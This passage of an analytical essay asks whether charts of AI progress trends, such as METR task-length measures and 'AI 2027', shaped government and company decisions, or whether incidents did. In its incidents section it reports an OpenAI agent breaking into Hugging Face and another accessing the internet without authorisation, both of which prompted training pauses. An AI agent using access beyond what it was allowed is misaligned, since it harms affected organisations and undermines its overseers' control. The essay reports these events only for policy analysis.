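Naam's data are also limited, covering two companies and, for Google, a single period. They seem a better guide than the benchmark chart to how AI will affect research jobs next year. But the time a newcomer takes on a task may be more relevant to whether a model could carry out a long attack on an unfamiliar network.

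### Who used the charts

Officials have seen trend charts, and one trend helped change how often governments receive advice about AI, a modest but traceable effect. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments support, appears yearly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explained why the report had added an interim update. Among other evidence, the article cited the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, which rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

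Effects on decisions are harder to trace. "AI 2027" drew nearly a million visits to its web page, and Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026). The article doesn't connect his reading to any policy.

AI companies have begun to include measures of the pace of progress in their rules. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic has room to disagree. OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It is unusual for a company to ask for such a requirement on itself, though OpenAI already publishes these figures and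 most of its rivals don't.

The clearest reactions came from people who follow AI closely. After METR's November report, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, had become extremely urgent. Paul Christiano, whose research centre METR grew out of, also called for a pause. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticises how people read the original chart, partly because the line has so few points, yet its author says the chart is one of the only things in years that made them expect human-level AI sooner. These accounts show that a chart can shift the opinions of people who already argue about AI, but they are a poor guide to how it affects legislators or voters.

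### Incidents as the rival explanation

In 2026 companies acted most visibly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused training twice, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July and after an agent accessed the internet without authorisation in September, and resumed when it had fixed the faults it found. OpenAI also reports that its staff's documented work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after the response to the Hugging Face incident.

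An incident is easier to act on than a trend because it has a date, a victim and a company that has to answer for it, and engineers can look for the flaw that the agents used. A doubling time doesn't identify a specific flaw to fix. Forecasters responded to the November report on Anthropic, which is about a trend, with urgent calls for a pause, while Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic hadn't slowed down.

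The incidents can't explain all of this legislation, because some of it passed before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. The European Union wrote its compute threshold into law in 2024, and California and New York followed in 2025. Compute measurements helped determine which companies those laws cover, but that doesn't mean charts of compute trends persuaded anyone to pass them.

OpenAI's August decision to slow down was also based partly on an incident, the break-in, and partly on a forecast of how capable its next model, Astra, would be. The forecast concerned only that model and didn't rest on a public trend line. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have slowed down anyway, or it might have added safeguards and carried on. Its safety work was already growing before July, so the incident seems to have sped up a change that had begun for other reasons.
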